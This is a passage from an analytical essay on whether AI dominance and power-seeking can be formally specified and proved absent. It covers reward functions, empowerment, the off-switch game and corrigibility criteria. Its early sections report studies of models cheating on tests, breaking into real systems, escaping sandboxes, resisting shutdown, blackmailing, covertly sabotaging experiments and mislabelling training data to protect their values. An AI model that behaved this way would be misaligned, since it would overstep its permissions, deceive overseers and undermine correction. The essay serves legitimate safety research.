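OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. These estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, two of the most capable models on the market are among those that cheat least, which is some evidence that competition does not always reward this kind of behaviour. Developers can measure cheating and train against it, so the result is less reassuring about behaviour they cannot measure.

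Other tests have found much more cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on similar tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. Strict instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but made four of the models cheat more.

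Cheating matters for predicting dominance because it shows a system pursuing its score in ways its developers did not want, though a model that fakes a test result has not gained control over anyone. According to Faisal, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour in research Anthropic published in August 2026.

### Reckless break-ins

In 2026 several AI agents broke into real computer systems while trying to complete exercises. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. Each exercise asked a Claude model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

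Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although in most reruns it continued.

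The models took control of other people's computers without permission, which is dominant behaviour whatever the cause. But Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions. They did not try to keep their access for later use. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's testing before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

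Other incidents look worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Anthropic's assessment also leaves out a separate British test, in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that this case did involve deception. Coordination and deception would both help a system seeking lasting control, but the OpenAI agents used them to get a better score.

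The most common complaint from ordinary users is that an agent did too much. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified reports, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports, unauthorised access in 6.6% and self-modification in 0.7%.

### Resistance to shutdown

Researchers have also tested whether models resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive of these studies, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned each model partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted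 in 88% to 95% of runs.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous because they did not make clear whether finishing the task mattered more than allowing a shutdown that would prevent it. When they gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting altogether. The models also complied when the instructions added that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

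This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which requires only that a model stay on because it has a task to finish. A clear instruction can override that reason, much as LeCun's penalty could stop the coffee robot from pressing its button, but someone has to foresee the conflict and write the instruction.

Thorstad thinks the study gives little reason to expect future systems to resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. It covered one task in which nothing serious could go wrong, and once the models were instructed to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to treat the resistance rates as forecasts. But a proof that a system accepts shutdown has to cover every case, so a single run in which the system disobeys a clear instruction shows that the claim is false.

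### Blackmail

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the supervisor in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

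Unlike cheating on a maths test, blackmail is an attempt to control a person. Researchers disagree about what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour while training Claude to behave well or to be capable. They now mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and so taught the model little about how to behave when acting on its own. On their account, the model therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI system in such a story might do.

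Their experiments support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were unrelated to blackmail.

If this explanation is right, it complicates the argument that AI systems lack a dominance drive because they did not evolve. Language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve, and that text includes stories about machines that fight for survival. Researchers at the University of California, who found that models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown, similarly suggested that the models may be following patterns of protectiveness in human data (Fortune, 2026). A system could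 imitate self-preservation in this way without having worked out that survival would help it reach a goal.

### Newer models

By 2026 the original scenarios no longer produced much blackmail. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored full marks on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage on models from several companies. Every model refused to carry out the espionage, and in the blackmail scenario the models refused or ran out of space while still deliberating. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

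A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, a project's leader had overruled an AI agent's objection to a planned experiment on another AI system. In the agent's role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Many other models also interfered, but almost always openly. In a different simulation, Gemini had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully, but it wrote "I can't risk being deleted", made unauthorised copies of its memory and kept one of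 them secret from its operator.

These rates do not measure how often such behavior occurs in real use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models and ran each model only 20 times per scenario. In 12 of its 20 runs of the first simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test.

In another experiment, on control over training, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI system had followed its operator's instructions. The system had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. That rate fell to 16.7% when it was told that the opposite label would do so. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but Lynch and colleagues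 had chosen refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to defend.

Omohundro predicted that goal-directed systems would guard their goals against modification. In this case, a model tried to protect values it approved of in future models, even though the decision belonged to the developers. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in about three quarters of cases, usually because it refused. Developers can see a refusal and decide how to respond, whereas a false label could enter the training data unnoticed.

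## Can dominance be defined precisely enough to rule out?

A proof rules out only behaviour that violates its specification P, so a limit of ten servers does not require the server agent to give any back. Researchers have proposed formulas that could replace the simple count, some measuring an agent's own power and others its effects on people. None of them matches dominant behaviour exactly, and a small numerical example shows where each one fails.

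### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company, the customer, uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. One morning the agent can do any of four things:

- wait;
- buy four servers that the customer has ordered;
- hire contractors, without asking anyone, to run fifty rented machines on its instructions;
- lock the customer in, by moving all its supplier records into a format that only the agent can read.

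A good specification would allow the agent to wait or buy and would forbid the other choices. Hiring gives the agent resources that nobody agreed to, and the lock-in makes the customer dependent on the agent. The invented figures below describe the situation after each choice.

| | Wait | Buy | Hire | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers the agent holds | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Jobs the agent could settle into | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
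| Chance that the customer dismisses the agent | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Goals the customer could reach | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Customer's profit | 100 | 130 or 80 | 100 | 105 |

The customer might want any of four goods, bought with or without the agent, which makes eight possible goals. Paying for the servers makes one of the goods unattainable. The lock-in removes the four goals that don't involve the agent. The servers bring a profit of 130, or 80 if they are faulty, which has a probability of 1/10. The contractors cover their own cost, and the lock-in saves a little on administration.

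### Limits on resources and permissions

The simplest specification sets a limit for each resource. If r(t) is the amount the agent holds at time t and L is the limit, P is the condition that r(t) ≤ L for all t. Induction can prove this, as it did for the server agent.

With a limit of ten servers, the agent has to refuse the customer's order, because eight plus four is twelve. The limit does not affect the contractors or the lock-in, since neither changes the agent's server count. The customer could add a rule against hiring people, but the agent might then pay a firm that hires them. A rule against editing records would prevent the lock-in but also prevent the agent from doing its job.

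### The agent's own power

The exact formula that Turner and colleagues use for an agent's power in a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution the modeller chooses, and E is the average over that distribution. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with γ reducing the weight of later rewards as before. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

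To apply this to the purchasing agent, suppose that each job is permanent once the agent settles into it, that dismissal is permanent too, and that each of these states has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, and the reward for being dismissed is 1/2 on average. If the customer dismisses the agent with probability d, then

POWER = (1 − d) × n/(n + 1) + d/2.

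The agent's POWER is 0.70 if it waits, 0.82 if it buys servers or hires contractors, and 0.75 if it locks the customer in. Any cap on POWER low enough to prevent the lock-in therefore also prevents the purchase the customer ordered. The servers and the contractors get the same score because POWER depends on what the agent could do, not on whether anyone agreed to it.

The scores also depend on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only a function that rewards being switched off, the "off" state has the most POWER. Tarsney's result, that no complete ranking of power can predict what a random agent will choose, suggests a better formula would not remove this dependence. Turner and colleagues add that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek POWER would disempower others.

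Another measure, empowerment, needs no reward functions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, treat the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions A to its later observations O:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

I(A; O) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the action fully determines the observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

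The purchasing agent's empowerment is (1 − d) × log₂ m, where m is the number of jobs it can tell apart by their results. This is 1.27 bits if the agent waits and 2.54 bits if it buys the servers. If the contractors never report back, the six extra jobs they make possible all look the same to the agent, so m is only 4 and hiring them gives 1.60 bits. The lock-in gives 1.58 bits. A cap of two bits would therefore forbid buying the servers, the only purchase the customer wants, while allowing the hiring and the lock-in, which the customer doesn't want. Empowerment leaves out influence that the agent never observes, and that influence can be large.

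### A penalty for changing too much

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, take a different approach called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises the agent for changing its ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could then collect by pursuing auxiliary goal i. The sum is over all auxiliary goals. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

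The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent that expected a shutdown could escape the shutdown without penalty, since escaping would increase its abilities. In small grid worlds, agents trained this way often avoided damage that nobody had told them to avoid, even with only five random auxiliary goals.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two auxiliary goals, running computing jobs and staying in the customer's service. If it waits, it could score 4 on computing and 8 on staying. Buying the servers raises the first score to 9, so the penalty is 5. The lock-in raises the second to 10, so the penalty is 2. The scale is 4 + 8 = 12. If the ordinary reward is 1 for delivering the servers and 1/2 for the saving on administration, the net rewards are:

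- 1 − 5λ/12 for buying, which is worse than waiting once λ exceeds 2.4;
- 1/2 − 2λ/12 for the lock-in, which is worse than waiting only once λ exceeds 3.

No value of λ both prevents the lock-in and allows the purchase. Other auxiliary goals might distinguish the lock-in from the purchase, but the designer would have to know which goals reveal dependence.

The method also failed to stop the agent from disabling an off switch in one test, where the agent would otherwise be shut down after two steps. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1. Comparing the outcomes several steps later, with the agent doing nothing in between, gives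 a much larger penalty.

An agent can also be too cautious to finish its task. In these tests, this happened when λ was above 1, because finishing ended the episode and with it the ability to achieve any auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that such outcomes never happen, and someone still has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.

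### The power left to people

Dominance is something an agent does to people, so it may be better to measure their power directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define the power of a person h in a state s as

W(h, s) = log₂ Σ V(h, s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have. V is the probability that the person would reach g if they tried, given how the agent actually behaves. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, typically 2, so that goals the person can reach more reliably count for more. With ζ = 2, two goals the person would be certain to reach give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, but four goals with a probability of 1/2 each give log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

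If the customer can achieve any goal within reach with certainty, the customer has 3 bits of power when the agent waits or hires contractors, 2.58 when it buys the servers and 2 when it locks the customer in. A rule that the customer's power must never fall would forbid the lock-in, but it would also forbid buying the servers. It would allow hiring the contractors, who take nothing away from the customer. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention a similar rule and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. They prefer an agent that tends to choose actions that increase people's long-term power. Such an agent might ask for confirmation before an irreversible purchase, but it would eventually obey, because a customer whose orders never take effect has little power.

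A lock-in that offers the customer more would pass even the strict rule. Suppose the agent also finds four new goods for the customer but makes all eight available only through itself. The customer can still reach eight goals and has 3 bits, but can reach none of those goals if the agent fails. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan for a small chance that it will start to act randomly, or even against people, which would give it a reason to leave people other options.

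The analysis also includes an agent with a pause button and a destroy button. In most versions of the model, the agent disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if its help is valuable enough. An agent that protects human power, as this formula measures it, may therefore take away people's power over the agent.

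Applying empowerment to people instead can lead an assistant to offer them useless choices. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person who might have any of four goals. One offers seven switches that have nothing to do with those goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person reach any one goal at any one of the three steps, or none at all, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

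Any measure of one person's power can also miss what happens to others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in simulated grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, a bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds. Another firm may lose empowerment in the same way if the purchasing agent buys the last servers on the market. Heitzig and Potham's formula for a whole population addresses this by giving great weight to the people with the least power, so that no gain for one person can offset the loss of another's last choice between two options. The formula can account for the other firm only if the designer includes it in the model.

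### Harm compared with what?

A specification could instead forbid harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If U is how well off a person is and U₀ is how well off they would have been under the default, the expected harm is

h = E[max(0, U₀ − U)]

Because of the maximum, a benefit in one case cannot cancel harm in another. The default distinguishes harming people from failing to help them. If Alice does not give Bob her golf clubs, she has failed to benefit him but has not harmed him.

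Let U be the customer's profit and waiting be the default. Buying the servers then causes an expected harm of 1/10 × (100 − 80) = 2, although it raises the average profit to 125. Hiring and locking in cause no harm. A rule against any harm would again forbid the only action the customer wants.

If the default is instead to carry out the order, buying causes no harm, but waiting causes an expected harm of 9/10 × (130 − 100) = 27. The lock-in causes 22.5, so by this definition it is less harmful than doing nothing. Profit is also the wrong measure because it leaves out the customer's independence. The designer could add independence to U, but would have to assign it a value. With waiting as the default, the lock-in is harmful only if independence is worth more than the 5 that the lock-in saves.

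### A switch is easier to describe than influence

Some properties related to dominance are easy to write down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes a working off switch in one line:

functional(s) = 1 if f(s, wait, off) is in the set of "off" states, and 0 otherwise

Here f gives the state that follows s if the agent waits and a person presses "off". The property concerns one device, one human action and one result that everyone can recognise. A specification can require that no action changes functional(s) from 1 to 0. Nayebi's theorems about corrigible agents build on this definition.

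The requirement "the agent gains no undue influence" has none of these advantages. Influence can pass through prices, advice, friendships or a file format, so no short list of variables covers it. Whether it is undue also depends on how it came about. If the customer had read the terms and chosen to rely on the agent alone, the agent would have done nothing wrong, but the last column of the table would be the same. No formula that uses only those figures can distinguish the two cases.

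The designer could add consent to the model, but the customer might have consented because of misleading advice from the agent. The specification would then need a definition of misleading advice that covers statements that are true but selective. Ordinary persuasion also changes what people decide, and a correct warning about a bankrupt supplier may influence the customer more than a lie about a minor discount.

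The lock-in also leaves the off switch working. The customer can press it at any time, but would then be unable to buy anything.

### Must the specification describe everything else?

In the debate over Andrew Dickson's critique of provable safety, a supporter of proof-carrying code raised a more general problem. Programmers can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. Proving that the program is harmless to everything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the internet, so a proof of harmlessness would need a description of that database and every other system the program might reach. The commenter thought biology would be far harder still.

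Omohundro answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. On this approach, the owner of a database proves that no request can break it, so nobody has to prove that every program is harmless. This is a good approach for software, but nobody can redesign a purchasing manager to provably resist persuasion.

Another reply is that P can replace an exact definition of dominance with a stricter condition that is easy to state, as long as nothing that meets the condition is dominant. For example, P might limit the agent to one order a day, for one or two servers, from one of three approved suppliers. Including the option to send nothing, the agent has seven choices a day, which can carry at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. That is roughly 1,025 bits a year, about as much as 128 characters of plain text. An agent that can communicate only in this way has very little room to persuade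 anyone, hire anyone or edit the customer's records.

A person still has to judge whether these seven messages are harmless, since even a steady preference for one supplier could eventually drive the others out of business. But judging seven messages is far easier than judging everything an agent might write in an email. The restriction also makes the agent much less useful. It can't negotiate, find a new supplier or warn the customer about fraud, and it takes at least two days to order four servers. The designer can allow more messages, but each addition makes it harder to judge whether the whole set is harmless.

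### Motives and effects

All these formulas describe effects. A specification could instead describe a motive, by requiring that the agent never choose an action *because* it makes the customer dependent. This would fit the ordinary idea of undue influence better, and it would not need a list of every way to create dependence. The agent could change the file format because that was the cheapest option, but not to avoid dismissal.

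But the customer is equally dependent in both cases. The assistants that Yang and colleagues trained did not aim to weaken bystanders. Heitzig and Potham describe another accidental route to power, in which an AI system shares its research with people but only it understands some of the findings. A specification of effects would cover such cases if the model predicts them. A specification of motives is realistic only if somebody designed the program with clearly separate goals.

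### Many agents that all obey the rules

Even a perfect specification for one agent may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose a hundred firms of equal size buy from a supplier whose sales desk takes orders from people. The desk is the only way to buy without an AI agent, and it needs the trade of thirty firms to stay open. On the same day, the AI agents of eighty firms switch to a cheaper automated system. The desk closes, and all hundred firms now depend on their agents.

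Each agent could show that it made no difference. If any one of them had not switched, the desk would have had 21 customers instead of 20 and would still have closed. Any measure that compares an agent's action with doing nothing, while holding the other agents' actions fixed, gives each agent a loss of zero. Richens, Beard and Thompson similarly conclude that an officer who does not rescue a drowning soldier does no harm if the soldier would have died anyway.

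Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like this could happen to whole societies. As AI systems take over more of the work of running economies and governments, people could lose their influence over those institutions, even without a hostile system or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a gradual loss of control that no single agent or event causes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a reason to doubt the forecast, but in the sales desk example, the desk closes without any further progress in AI.

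To rule out this kind of loss, a proof would have to treat all the agents together as the system S and include the market in its model of the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the more modest step of looking for losses of human power in a system's logs. Their method compares how often users reach their goal with how often they would reach it by chance. They warn against training a system on this score, because that would corrupt the measurement.

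A rule for each agent can sometimes protect the whole group. If a hundred firms each have an agent that must place at least 30% of the firm's orders through the sales desk, the desk keeps at least 100 × 0.3 = 30 firms' worth of trade and stays open. The proof takes one line, but it holds only if all hundred firms adopt the rule, and they would have to accept slower orders even in years when the desk was in no danger of closing.

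## What has been proved about agents designed not to seek power?

No formula captures dominance exactly, but researchers have proved narrower properties of agents they designed themselves. For example, they have proved that an aircraft's control program picks the least harmful of the plans it has, and that an agent gains nothing by disabling its off switch. In some of these proofs the good behaviour follows from a more general goal, while in others the designer rewards it directly.

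### Agents with written plans

A symbolic agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit statements. A typical plan has the form "if this event occurs and these beliefs hold, take these steps", so a model checker can follow the agent's decisions one at a time. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe such an agent for an unmanned aircraft. It normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. When none of them applies or works, it requests new ones from a route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the harms it risks, and the agent chooses by a fixed ranking of those harms.

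In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and to the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right risks damage to the aircraft and a collision with a person (rank 3). Going straight on risks a collision with a manned aircraft (rank 4). The agent first compares the worst harm in each plan, so it turns left.

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may keep matching the agent's evasive turns. One of the properties they verified is

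□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes", φ₃ is a collision with something on the ground, and φ₄ is a collision with an aircraft. So whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes every plan it has not yet tried risks hitting either something on the ground or an aircraft. The checker let the other aircraft appear or vanish at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. This produced 54 states, and each property took less than half a minute to check.

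The later journal article *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof does not cover whether those beliefs are true. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers and their labels by hand.

The proof also assumes that the ranking is correct. The printed code for the runway scenario lists the four ranks in reverse order, probably by mistake. An agent that used those numbers would drive on towards the manned aircraft, but it could still pass a check that it always picks the plan it ranks least bad. In the talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives the example of a smart home that will not evacuate people from a fire. Its ethical theory forbids intending any harm, and its designers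 counted making people leave the house as a small harm. Because leaving is the means of making people safe, the harm counts as intended and the theory forbids it. Dennis therefore recommends checking particular cases and the overriding safety requirements, as well as the decision procedure.

A designer could give the purchasing agent the same structure, with "makes the customer dependent" as the worst-ranked harm. A model checker could then prove that the agent never picks a plan with that label while it has a better one. But if the planner labelled the lock-in as a change of file format, the agent could still choose it. The ranking also permits any harm when every other plan is worse, so the designer would have to make sure the agent can always choose to do nothing.

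### The off-switch game

A more flexible agent works out its own plans to maximise some measure of value, so it may find a reason to avoid shutdown that nobody gave it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* what goal would remove that reason. Their robot aims to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person values. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

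Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Let U be the value of the action, and let switching off be worth 0. An informed person who never errs allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting for the person's decision is worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, so on average waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Russell's coffee robot had a reason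 to disable the person because it was certain that fetching coffee was the right goal, whereas this robot treats the person's decision as information about what the goal should be.

The incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the action is good with probability p and the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e and acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p).

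| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that stops waiting switches itself off in the first row and acts without permission in the others. A robot that is 99% sure bypasses anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time, for that person's benefit. This is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning leads an overconfident robot to overrule a competent adult.

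The value of waiting also depends on which kind of mistake the person makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might have and to people who err more often about bad actions than about good ones. In the first row of the table, a person who wrongly blocks half of the good actions reduces the value of waiting from 6 to 3. A person who wrongly approves half of the bad ones reduces it to 2. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth −2, the same as acting. The paper's main theorem is misprinted, giving one probability where the proof has the opposite one. Proof-checking software would have rejected the misprinted version, but the paper's proof is an ordinary one written for human readers.

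A designer cannot solve the problem just by making the robot less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies produces less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn only from the person. If the robot in the first row could discover the action's value by itself, it could disable the switch, investigate and then decide. That would be worth 6, compared with 5.3 for waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time.

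The biggest assumption is that the robot aims to maximise the person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving an agent this goal a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents usually treat their goal as settled. If so, they resemble the case in the last row of the table.

### What accepting correction involves

An agent can fail to accept correction in more ways than by disabling a switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set out five criteria for the goal of an agent with a shutdown button:

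1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

More generally, they want a corrigible agent not to deceive its programmers, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

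The second and third criteria place opposing demands on the reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and someone will press the button with probability 1/2. The designer gives the agent a reward c for shutting down after a press. By misleading people, the agent could reduce the probability of a press to 1/10, but its work would then be worth only 9. Misleading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, while honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, so the agent misleads them if c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the probability of a press to 9/10 with the same loss to its work, it would do so whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm so that people press the button.

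As the effort needed to mislead people approaches zero, only c = 10 removes both incentives. The designer would have to exactly match the reward to the value of the agent's work, and that value changes with the circumstances. Even a perfect match only makes the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all five criteria.

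They also doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough. An agent told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn from people, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about what the person really values, so it avoids this problem only if the designer has described that correctly.

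Thorstad leaves the third criterion out of his version of the problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) goes further by proposing an AI system whose main goal is to switch itself off. Developers would keep it in a sandbox inside a second, stronger sandbox, with the off switch between the two. If the system became able to escape the inner sandbox, it would press the switch before it could do any damage outside.

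Conitzer gives an informal theorem that developers would then never create a dangerous system. It assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that abilities do not jump past that stage. It also assumes that the system really pursues the goal of switching itself off, and that people stop building stronger systems once one has done so. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that no engineer can guarantee that people will stop.

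*The Law of Stop* also describes three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions of rationality often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. Patience makes an agent more useful but can also strengthen this incentive. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's own proposal, an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between shutting down earlier and later. Such an agent can still lack a preference between two options after one improves slightly, whereas exact indifference would disappear, so the designer does not need to match the rewards perfectly.

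Others claim to have met most or all of the criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method for modifying any goal so that it meets four of the five, with an extension for the agents it builds. *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, an online post, defends a 2019 design that, under stated conditions, provably meets all five criteria and a sixth.

### Five ranked rewards

Nayebi's design, whose definition of a working off switch appeared earlier, also aims to meet all five criteria. The agent maximises a weighted sum

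U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

in which the weights decrease from α₁ to α₅:

- U₁, deference, is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for a person's answer. It is −1 if the agent acts without asking or switches itself off.
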